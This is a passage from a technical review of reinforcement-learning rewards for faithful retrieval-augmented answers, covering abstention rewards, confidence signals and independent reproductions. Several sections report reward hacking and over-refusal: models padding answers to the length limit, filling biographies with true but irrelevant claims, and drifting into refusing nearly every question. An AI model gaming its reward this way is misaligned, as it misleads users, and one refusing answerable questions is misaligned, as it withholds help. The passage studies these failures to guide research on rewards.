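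Multiplication has a drawback too, because a correct response with the lowest reliance in its group earns 0, the same as a wrong one. The evidence for multiplying is also slight, since it averaged 83.1% over the seven tests and adding averaged 82.9%. When the reliance score used the average over documents, adding was better, at 83.0% against 82.4%.

The combined reward therefore needs reference answers, and even the version without them needs documents marked as supporting. These marks protect against misleading pages. If a response repeats a falsehood from an unmarked page, removing the marked documents would barely change the response's probability, so it would earn little or no reward. If the program instead tested every retrieved page, removing the misleading one would lower that probability sharply, and the response would earn a high reward.

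*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from Meta, avoids the marks by relying on the model's own citations. Its reward is the log-likelihood of a statement given only the cited sentences, minus its log-likelihood when those sentences are missing. Training with this reward raised citation F1, a measure of whether citations are complete and relevant, from 73.8 to 77.9. However, each training pair contained the same statements with different citations, so the method improves the citations rather than the statements. The better-scoring citations tended to be longer, so Chuang and colleagues padded the rejected ones with random nearby sentences to stop the model from simply citing more.

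### Results against accuracy and citation rewards

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 74,109 examples, then trained them with GRPO under different rewards. The accuracy reward depends on whether the response contains the reference answer, and the citation reward is the share of supporting documents that the response cites. The first number in each cell below is average accuracy on three sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The second is accuracy on PRGB, which tests faithfulness by using placeholders in the documents so that a model cannot answer from memory.

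| Reward | 8B, with reasoning | 8B, without reasoning | 30B, with reasoning | 30B, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | 76.1 / 84.7 | 70.3 / 74.1 | 75.1 / 84.5 | 73.5 / 73.8 |
| Accuracy | 79.0 / 86.7 | 74.6 / 76.6 | 79.4 / 85.9 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Citation | 76.8 / 85.8 | 73.3 / 74.9 | 77.8 / 85.2 | 74.5 / 75.5 |
| Accuracy and citation | 79.0 / 86.6 | 74.1 / 76.4 | 80.7 / 86.4 | 77.5 / 78.3 |
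| Contrastive | 78.4 / 88.1 | 74.9 / 76.6 | 80.7 / 89.5 | 77.7 / 78.7 |
| Contrastive × accuracy | 80.0 / 89.4 | 76.0 / 77.6 | 81.4 / 88.9 | 78.5 / 79.3 |

The contrastive reward alone roughly matched or beat the accuracy reward on multi-hop questions, although it used no reference answers. On PRGB it was ahead by 0 to 3.6 points. The paper describes a lead of more than three points in every comparison, but its results do not support this. Multiplying the contrastive reward by accuracy gave the best multi-hop results in all four settings, by 0.7 to 1.1 points over the next best reward. The paper reports no repeat training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but their direction is fairly consistent.

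### Two kinds of collapse

These runs used no KL penalty. Tan and colleagues tried one in preliminary tests, with the coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05. Every run with the penalty collapsed within 20 steps, with falling rewards and garbled or repetitive text. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the reward, which encourages the model to make its responses more probable, and the penalty, which discourages any change from the starting model.

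This explanation is incomplete, because the same conflict exists with any reward. An overly strong penalty would normally slow learning rather than produce garbled text. A weaker penalty might have worked, since the Binary RAR runs used values of 0.001 and 0.003.

A different collapse occurred without any change to the reward formula. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,839 questions and then trained it with the contrastive reward multiplied by accuracy. The table gives averages over five question sets.

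| Stage | Token F1 | Exact match | Accepted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.3% |
| After 80 steps | 59.2% | 47.1% | 69.3% |
| After 300 steps | 12.8% | 0% | 58.5% |

The model had learned to give the answer and then keep writing until it reached the 32-token limit. The correctness check allows this because it ignores anything added to the reference answer. Padding still raises the reward even with the division by the square root of length. The average reward rose from 0.16 in the steps where no response reached the limit to 0.35 in those where every response did.

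GPT-4o still accepted most of the answers, so Hsu and colleagues describe the collapse as a change of form rather than a loss of content. But its acceptance rate was almost 11 points lower than at the best checkpoint, so the padding probably damaged the content somewhat too.

The experiment used far less fine-tuning data than the original training and calculated the reward with a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training, so it does not show that the original training would eventually collapse. In the original experiments, response length levelled off. But the formula creates an incentive to add text in both cases, and a stricter correctness check would remove some of that incentive.

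### When confidence alone is the reward

CTRL-RAG subtracts the confidence the model would have had without the document. Simpler methods reward confidence directly, or reward agreement among the model's responses. Researchers have tested these simpler methods mainly on mathematics and programming.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five such rewards on mathematics problems. One of them, majority voting, gives 1 to responses with the group's most common answer and 0 to the others. Accuracy at first rose about as much as in training with reference answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

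The formula for the optimum in the previous section helps explain this. With a majority-vote reward, each round moves the model towards a policy in which the odds of the most common answer are e^(1/β) times higher. The next round starts from the new probabilities, so over many rounds nearly all the probability goes to the answer the model favoured at the start, whether or not it is right. He and colleagues used a related confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three of them.

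The reward formula affects how the responses deteriorate. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. A KL penalty does not reliably help. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), adding the penalty to an entropy reward made responses collapse to very short ones instead of growing to the maximum length, but did not improve final accuracy.

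Confidence can also become a worse guide to correctness as training proceeds. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) found that entropy at the most important tokens fell faster in wrong attempts than in right ones, so the model ended up more confident in its mistakes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes pure confidence rewards from methods that check correctness separately, including those that use confidence to penalise wrong answers.

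A misleading retrieved document can also make a model confidently wrong. Hsu and colleagues had an untrained Llama-3.1-8B answer about 5,000 questions from ten retrieved passages, one passage at a time. Judge models marked 28.9% of the passages as misleading. The average entropy of the first answer token was 1.22 for these passages and 1.33 for the others, so the model was slightly more confident when misled.

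Choosing the answer with the highest confidence from the ten still gave a higher F1 score than using the top-ranked passage, 51.5% against 47.7%. Yet the chosen answer came from a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than with a random choice. This experiment selected answers instead of training on them, but a reward for confidence would favour the same ones. Better search may not help, because the stronger retrieval systems in the study returned more misleading passages, up to 35.0%.

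### Attention as a warning signal

Other researchers look inside the network for signs of hallucination. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, use attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. Each head produces a vector, and for some heads the length of this vector tends to differ between true and false answers. The researchers trained a small classifier on these lengths, using pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It gives each new answer a risk score H from 0 to 1, and the reward is

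token F1 − 0.08 × H

Three adapted copies of one model share this reward. One rewrites the question, another selects documents and the third writes the answer. GPT-4o-mini checked the answers for unsupported claims on RAGTruth, a test of faithfulness to supplied documents. With Qwen3-8B, it found such claims in 21.2% of answers, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system. With Llama3-8B, the rates were 24.7% and 30.3%.

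These differences may not come from the attention signal. Jia and colleagues also trained their system without the classifier, but for that version they report only accuracy, not the hallucination rate. On RAGTruth, F1 was 44.4% without the classifier and 47.9% with it. When they shuffled the risk scores among answers, F1 was 46.2%, although recall fell. About half of the gain in F1 therefore did not depend on identifying the risky answers.

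The classifier also learned from questions without documents, so it estimates general truthfulness rather than agreement with evidence. In one example, the selected passages did not give a cause of death, and the model answered "not mentioned". The classifier gave this honest reply a high risk score, which lowered its reward.

### Predicting reliance from hidden states

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea behind CTRL-RAG. It uses two small classifiers whose inputs are the model's hidden states, the vectors the network computes as it processes text. One predicts whether the model could answer the question without searching, and the other predicts whether the answer would change without the retrieved passages. To train the classifiers, the researchers run the model on separate calibration questions with search switched off, or with the passages deleted just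 before the final answer. During reinforcement learning, the classifiers' predictions replace these runs.

Let b be the predicted probability that the model can answer without searching, and d the predicted probability that its answer depends on the passages. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus:

- after a search, the bonus is proportional to d × (1 − b), minus a small cost if the model searched more than once;
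- without a search, the bonus is proportional to b.

The method rewards every correct answer more than any wrong one, so it still needs reference answers. It gives the most credit for using documents when the model could not have answered without them.

On Natural Questions, the three-billion-parameter model scored 45.3% on exact match, compared with 35.2% for *Search-R1*, and searched 2.1 times per question instead of 3.3. These are averages over four training runs. Its lead in accuracy over the best competing methods could be due to chance. On 600 questions, people judged 36.0% of its answers both correct and supported, close to the 35.5% for a model trained with GPT-5 as the judge.

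Removing the bonus for relying on evidence lowered accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA slightly, from 36.8% to 35.4%. A score for how consistently answers responded to altered evidence fell much more, from 0.97 to 0.80. The internal signal therefore seems to affect how the model uses documents more than its accuracy.

The classifiers need to be updated as the model changes. Cheng and colleagues retrained theirs every 25 updates. At checkpoint 150, the classifier for reliance on evidence scored 0.88 with retraining and 0.59 without it, on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jia and colleagues keep their classifier fixed throughout training. They also keep the underlying model fixed and train only small added components, which may slow the loss of accuracy, but they do not report the classifier's accuracy after training.

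## How should the reward treat "I don't know" and confidence?

A model whose documents do not contain the answer can guess or abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is never worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any such right-or-wrong grading. They add that it also applies to RAG, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. They mainly criticize the tests that developers compete on. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gives "I don't know" partial credit at most.

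### When answering pays

A three-level reward separates abstentions from errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer costs λ. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than a when

p > (λ + a) / (1 + λ)

If the reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above one half. Other values can move this threshold.

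| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

The two rows at 75% are the same reward on different scales, so GRPO treats them identically. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, because the right level of caution depends on the use.

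### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO and rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The training questions came from CRAG, which supplies up to 50 web pages per question. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model checked each answer against a reference. For comparison, they also trained with a binary reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, which in GRPO gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

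The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over four question sets. Wei and colleagues call the wrong answers hallucinations, but that percentage measures factual correctness, not faithfulness to the documents.

| Model | Untrained | Binary reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no retrieval | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
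| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts, and produced the most right answers. For Llama with retrieval, switching to the three-level reward reduced wrong answers by 28.9 points and right answers by 7.8 points, so about four in five of the additional abstentions replaced a wrong answer.

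Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These results are for Llama with retrieval on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As expected, the model abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 mostly replaced wrong answers, but raising it to 0.5 replaced more right answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, using right answers minus wrong answers as their measure. That measure counts an abstention as 0, the same value as the reward they favor. If an abstention were worth half a point, the reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The choice depends on how much errors harm users. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer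 In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the abstention reward as a setting that trades accuracy against errors.

The three-level reward is sensitive to how the program checks answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right. False rejections are a likely cause. If a check rejects a share b of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being right is marked right with probability p(1 − b). The 50% confidence threshold for answering then becomes 0.5/(1 − b). At b = 0.2 it rises to 62.5%, and at b = 0.5 or more, even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it. In the human evaluation described earlier, exact match rejected more than half of InstructGPT's right answers.

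### How training drifts into refusing everything

A model can also abstain too often when the check is accurate. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with the same three-level reward. Abstentions rose from 6.0% to 53.6%, and correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.0% of the questions and answered 11.9% correctly.

Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups are common early in training, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in them. Groups that contain right answers can favor answering instead, but a model that abstains on everything no longer produces any. Its rewards are then all equal, so it stops learning.

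Their remedy makes the reward depend on the group of responses. If any response is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In a first stage of training, some questions use a plain binary reward, which gives abstention no advantage over error. On Natural Questions, Llama then gave 42.7% right answers, 16.7% wrong answers and 40.6% abstentions. The share of right answers was 7.8 points higher than with the fixed reward, and the share of wrong answers was 5.2 points higher.

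Part of the change probably comes from a lower threshold. If the model gets a question right only 20% of the time, there is still an 83% chance that at least one of eight responses is right, and in that case the reward penalises abstention as much as error.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a KL penalty may not prevent the drift. In this analysis, the effects of the reward and the KL penalty on whether the model answers are both multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the probability that the model attempts an answer. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The penalty therefore weakens as the model stops answering, which is when the penalty is needed.

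The total KL penalty for abstaining on every question is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the KL divergence is about ln(1/0.12) = 2.1. With β at 0.001, the value Wei and colleagues used, this lowers the objective by only 0.002.

According to Che and colleagues, the collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the same parameters control abstention across many questions. Within ten updates in their tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their proof covers only simplified models. If the first condition also applies to standard language models, retrieval should make collapse less likely by raising the average chance of a correct answer. Wei and colleagues' models did abstain less with retrieval, though this could also be because retrieval made the questions easier, so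 fewer warranted abstention.

GRPO can also override the intended confidence threshold. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions worth 0 and the eighth is an answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. Once abstentions dominate, a reward designed for a 90% threshold therefore behaves as if the threshold were 50%.

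Che and colleagues propose separating the answer from the decision to abstain. The model always answers and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward for the report is 1 − (y − c)², a formula known as the Brier score, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer also receives an additional reward. The average score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right, so overstating confidence lowers it. Developers choose a threshold only when they deploy the model, and the system withholds any answer whose reported confidence falls below it. In Che and colleagues' language-model experiments, this method raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

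*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps abstention as an action for search agents but adjusts its reward during training. The reward starts higher for questions the model is less able to answer. It then falls towards −1 if the model abstains too often across a batch and rises towards 1 if the model abstains too rarely.

### CalibraRL

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, add confidence to the three-level reward for RAG. The model answers from five retrieved passages or says "I don't know". Its confidence c is not a number it reports but the average probability of the tokens in its answer. An answer earns

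2y − 1 − λ(c − y)²

where λ now sets the weight of the confidence term. With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores −1.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.04 at 0.2. A right answer scores 0.99 and 0.36 at the same confidences. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 0.5, which halves the confidence term, so the two wrong answers score about −1.41 and −1.02.

The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses to the same question. The program counts the right and wrong answers, leaving out abstentions, and estimates the probability q that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half. It starts by assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each abstention earns 0.5 × (2q − 1).

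| Right answers in group | Wrong answers in group | q | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.97 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.81 | +0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | −0.31 |

A fixed reward of 0 for abstaining already works in the same direction as the adaptive reward, because GRPO compares it with the group average. In a group of three right answers, one wrong answer and four abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −0.38 with the fixed reward. The adaptive reward strengthens the effect, with an advantage of −0.55 if we ignore the confidence term. If every response is an abstention, q stays at 0.5 and all the rewards are 0, so this method cannot recover from a complete collapse into abstention either.

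The confidence term also makes rewards differ slightly in groups where every answer is right, and GRPO can magnify those differences in favour of the most confident answers.

The next table shows the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, calculated from the published scores. All four versions of each model received the same passages.

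| Model | Untrained | Binary reward | TruthRL's reward | CalibraRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32.9 / 30.7 / 36.5 | 53.8 / 46.1 / 0.1 | 42.2 / 20.3 / 37.5 | 36.0 / 14.2 / 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 / 35.3 / 25.4 | 55.3 / 44.7 / 0.0 | 38.3 / 22.9 / 38.8 | 40.0 / 19.2 / 40.8 |

Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones with CalibraRL than with TruthRL's reward. For Llama, right and wrong answers both fell by about six points, so the model only became more cautious. It abstained on half of the questions, although Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive reward partly to discourage unnecessary abstention.

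Replacing TruthRL's reward with the full reward raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 64.6% to 68.7% for Llama and from 60.3% to 65.2% for Qwen. Removing the confidence term lowered these figures to 67.3% and 64.5%, and fixing the abstention reward at 0 instead lowered them to 67.1% and 64.5%. Removing both changes would leave TruthRL's reward, so for Qwen either change alone gave most of the improvement, and adding the other contributed less than a point. Each result comes from a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

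Training also narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% across the two models and three question sets. However, this gap covers only the questions the model answered, so it could narrow if the model abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly, even if its confidence in its other answers did not change. Zhang and colleagues also compared CalibraRL only with the untrained models.

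### GRACE

TruthRL and CalibraRL reward a right answer even if the documents do not support it. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to judge whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. If they are, the model quotes the evidence and answers. Otherwise, it must signal that they are insufficient, and may then offer an unscored answer from memory.

To create training examples, GRACE retrieves passages with several search methods. For half of the examples, a program makes sure the passages that contain the evidence are present. For the other half, it removes them and substitutes distracting ones. The reward then has three stages:

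1. A response in the required format earns 0.5, and any other response earns 0.
2. A correct judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient earns another 1. After a wrong judgement, scoring stops.
3. If the evidence is sufficient and the model says so, it earns further credit for the word overlap of its quotation and its answer with the references.

The third stage favours answering. If that stage is worth 1 on average, claiming that the evidence is sufficient increases the expected reward whenever the probability that it is sufficient exceeds one third.

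The table shows how often the models answered correctly when the evidence was present and how often they signalled a problem when it was missing. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers.

| Model | HotpotQA: present / missing | QASPER: present / missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 89.5% / 60.8% | 78.8% / 42.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 91.6% / 66.2% | 74.3% / 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.4% / 89.2% | 70.6% / 30.7% |
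| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 88.9% / 44.6% | 70.1% / 74.5% |

On QASPER, both models became much better at recognising missing evidence, with little or moderate loss in answer quality. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama abstained far too often. GRACE overcorrected this, and the trained model missed more than half of the cases with missing evidence. Balanced training data therefore limit over-refusal but don't guarantee a balanced model. Training for only one of the two goals can be worse. Qwen3-4B trained with TrustAlign, an earlier method, recognised missing evidence in 96.6% of the HotpotQA cases but answered only 11.5% of the answerable questions correctly.

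GRACE also includes a small test of partial credit. When exact match replaced word overlap in the third stage, the share of correct answers hardly changed (92.6% with exact match, 91.6% with word overlap), but the overlap between quoted and reference evidence fell from 70.4% to 21.8%. Partial credit seems useful for selecting passages, which a model will rarely reproduce exactly, although the test used the same overlap measure as the reward.

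### Abstention without reference answers

TruthRL, KARL and CalibraRL all need reference answers to check whether an answer was right. CalibraRL doesn't need labels showing which questions the model can answer, because it estimates this from the group of sampled answers. GRACE needs both reference answers and marked evidence. Binary RAR needs no reference answers, and its model learned to abstain because "I don't know" contradicts nothing.

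By contrast, the graded reward that Yin and colleagues designed, which also needs no references, encourages the model to invent an answer when the documents lack one. It treats "I don't know" like any other response that is too short, so abstaining earns less than a longer answer full of errors, unless the untrained model also made no claims.

A three-level reward could use the documents instead, giving +1 if they support every claim, 0 for an abstention and −1 otherwise. For long answers, this would make the model too cautious. The 20-claim answers in the earlier example had only a 36% chance of containing no errors, so the model would do better to abstain. Applying the reward to each claim would let the model omit doubtful claims and keep the rest, but it would still need a separate incentive to include the important facts.

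## Do the gains survive independent tests, and how often are the automatic checkers wrong?

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the methods, and many rely on a language model to decide which claims are wrong. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual. They reran each method in a set-up close to the original, then compared all five on one model.

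One of the five is the Meta training by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. Its reward combines precision with bonuses for detail and relevance. The five do not include Binary RAR or the reward of Yin and colleagues. All the models answered from memory, without documents.

| Method | Training signal | Published result | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Response pairs ranked by share of true claims | Helpfulness win rate of 51.2% against standard training | 37.7% |
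| FactAlign | Labels for responses and for single sentences | Precision and detail combined: up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | 2 for a right answer, 1 for refusing, −1 for a wrong one | Accuracy on attempted questions: 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision, detail and relevance | Biography precision: 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Depends on whether the model seems to know the answer | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

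None of the methods' results were reproduced in full, though some failures have an obvious cause. The FactAlign rerun left out part of the original training data, and the originally released model did beat the model it was trained from by 2.7 points. FLAME improved the accuracy of biographies by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6.

KnowRL's gain reproduced, but it is misleading because the accuracy figure leaves out refusals. On 500 short factual questions, the released model refused 93.0%, compared with 10.2% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward encourages this because refusing gives a higher average reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. In four of the five reruns, the final model refused about 97% of questions or more. The fifth rerun used both preliminary fine-tuning and a learning rate ten times lower than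 in the released code, and its model hardly refused at all.

### The same test for all five methods

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. VeriScore compared the claims in long answers with web search results, and a language model then filtered out claims irrelevant to the prompt. The table gives precision before and after this filter.

| Model | Biographies | General questions |
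|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% / 28.3% | 61.8% / 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% / 29.4% | 62.1% / 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% / 28.4% | 59.8% / 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% / 23.7% | 58.2% / 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% / 30.1% | 62.4% / 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% / 37.2% | 10.1% / 9.7% |

No method substantially beat the untrained model. FAITH led on biographies only because its answers were a few words long and contained less than one claim on average. The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's 1.7 points on biographies, in a filtered score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. The score counts 20 supported claims as a full answer, and the gain was no longer significant when that number was raised to 23.

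This tests short, low-compute training more than the rewards themselves. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once and trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, leaving the rest of the model fixed. FactGRPO trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first fifth of training to 0.718 in the last. Across the methods, the final stage of training changed precision on long answers by less than three points. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, but almost all of that loss came from the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

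### True but irrelevant claims

The reruns also confirmed a loophole in the Meta reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. Nearly all the claims in this reply were true, so it scored 0.93 for precision. The model was trained without the relevance bonus, but including the bonus would not close the loophole, because it adds at most 0.1. An informative biography that scored 0.80 for precision and won the relevance comparison would total only 0.90.

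The loophole remained in a second run with the full reward. For all models that answered at length, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions.

It is less clear that training made the padding worse. On biographies, the filter lowered the untrained model's precision by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by only 4.1. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant true claims, at the bottom of a range that reached 46%. On general questions, however, FactGRPO's precision fell the most, by 15.3 points. The filter also makes the padding look worse than it is. Two of the researchers checked its decisions and found that it was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the real falls in precision may be little more than half as large.

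### Graded against binary, again

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues compared the graded VeriScore reward with Binary RAR, using both as baselines for their own method. Their full results cover five models. Each cell below gives the average over five test sets, first for a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, then for precision alone.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
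|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 / 56.4 | 59.5 / 54.4 | 60.1 / 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 / 62.9 | 68.0 / 63.0 | 68.1 / 62.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 / 55.1 | 59.9 / 55.5 | 59.7 / 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 / 60.2 | 65.2 / 60.3 | 65.8 / 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 / 62.7 | 69.2 / 64.9 | 68.5 / 63.8 |

The two rewards differ by at most 0.7 points on the combined score, and each scores higher on some models. The largest gap in precision, 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B, comes almost entirely from one test set. For both Llama models, the combined score rose because answers contained more supported claims, while precision stayed level or fell.

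More surprisingly, neither Binary RAR nor the graded reward did much for Qwen3-8B, the model on which Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported their best results. They had found that Binary RAR lowered the rate of false claims in biographies by about 30 percentage points, but when Luo and colleagues tested it, precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. Poor settings or short training could explain this, since researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. The scores also don't measure general answer quality, where Binary RAR had its clearest lead over the graded reward.

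Luo and colleagues propose supervised training instead of a reward. VeriScore labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely on the reliable steps. Every model trained on these examples scored 3.3 to 4.3 points higher on the combined score than it did when trained with either reward. VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final scores, which may have favoured this method.

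Giving the model documents helped more than any of this training. Retrieved evidence raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4, and the supervised method then added two points. On FAVA, a set of questions that need facts from several sources, documents added only two points. Luo and colleagues report no results with documents for either reward, so their comparison is weak evidence about which one is better for RAG.

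### The same answers, different scores

Some disagreement between studies may come from measurement. Amatya and colleagues rescored identical answers in several ways.

- Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for models that answered at length. FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.
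- Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA.
- Leaving out answers with no claims, instead of scoring them zero, raised FAITH's precision on general questions from 10.1% to 78.1%.
- Extracting claims twice from the same answers gave identical lists less than half of the time.

These changes are larger than most of the differences between methods. In RAG, the supplied documents are the evidence for judging faithfulness, which removes the first problem but not the other three.

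### How often VeriScore is wrong

To test VeriScore's accuracy, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They judged whether the search results supported each claim, and counted unclear cases as unsupported. They agreed on 78% of the claims, so some were hard for people to judge too.

Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims were supported.

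The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0. If the audit's rates apply to all of them, about 17 claims were supported, and VeriScore missed 5.5 of these (32%) and accepted 3% of the unsupported claims. These estimates are rough because the audit deliberately included equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, and its rates exclude claims on which the two people disagreed.

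### What one-sided errors do to a reward

Suppose a checker randomly rejects 32% of correct claims and accepts 3% of wrong ones. Claim precision would still rank responses correctly on average, but single comparisons would become unreliable. If response A has five correct claims and response B has four correct and one wrong, A would score higher 54% of the time, B would score higher 21% of the time, and they would tie 25% of the time. Like other random errors, these mostly slow learning.

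Systematic errors do more harm. A search engine finds evidence for well-known facts more easily than for obscure ones, so a reward for precision probably favours common knowledge over specific detail, even when both are true. This may have contributed to the drift towards general statements that Chen, Asai and colleagues saw with the VeriScore reward.

The same checker's errors would distort an all-or-nothing reward much more, because every claim would have to be judged supported. Response A would pass only 15% of the time, although all its claims are correct, while response D, with one correct claim, would pass 68% of the time. An answer with 20 correct claims would pass about once in 2,000 attempts. Training would strongly favour very short answers.

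Binary RAR avoids most of this problem because it fails a response only for a contradiction. The audit did not measure how often the verifier wrongly reports a contradiction.

### Checking against supplied documents

RAGTruth provides a test closer to RAG. It contains summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses, all written by models and paired with their source material. Human annotators marked the words that the source did not support.

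In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well several models detect responses that contain at least one such error. They also used GRPO to train a Qwen3-4B detector on RAGTruth's human labels.

| Checker | Share of flagged responses that had an error | Share of responses with errors that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.0% | 98.7% |
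| Trained 4B detector | 85.9% | 71.6% |

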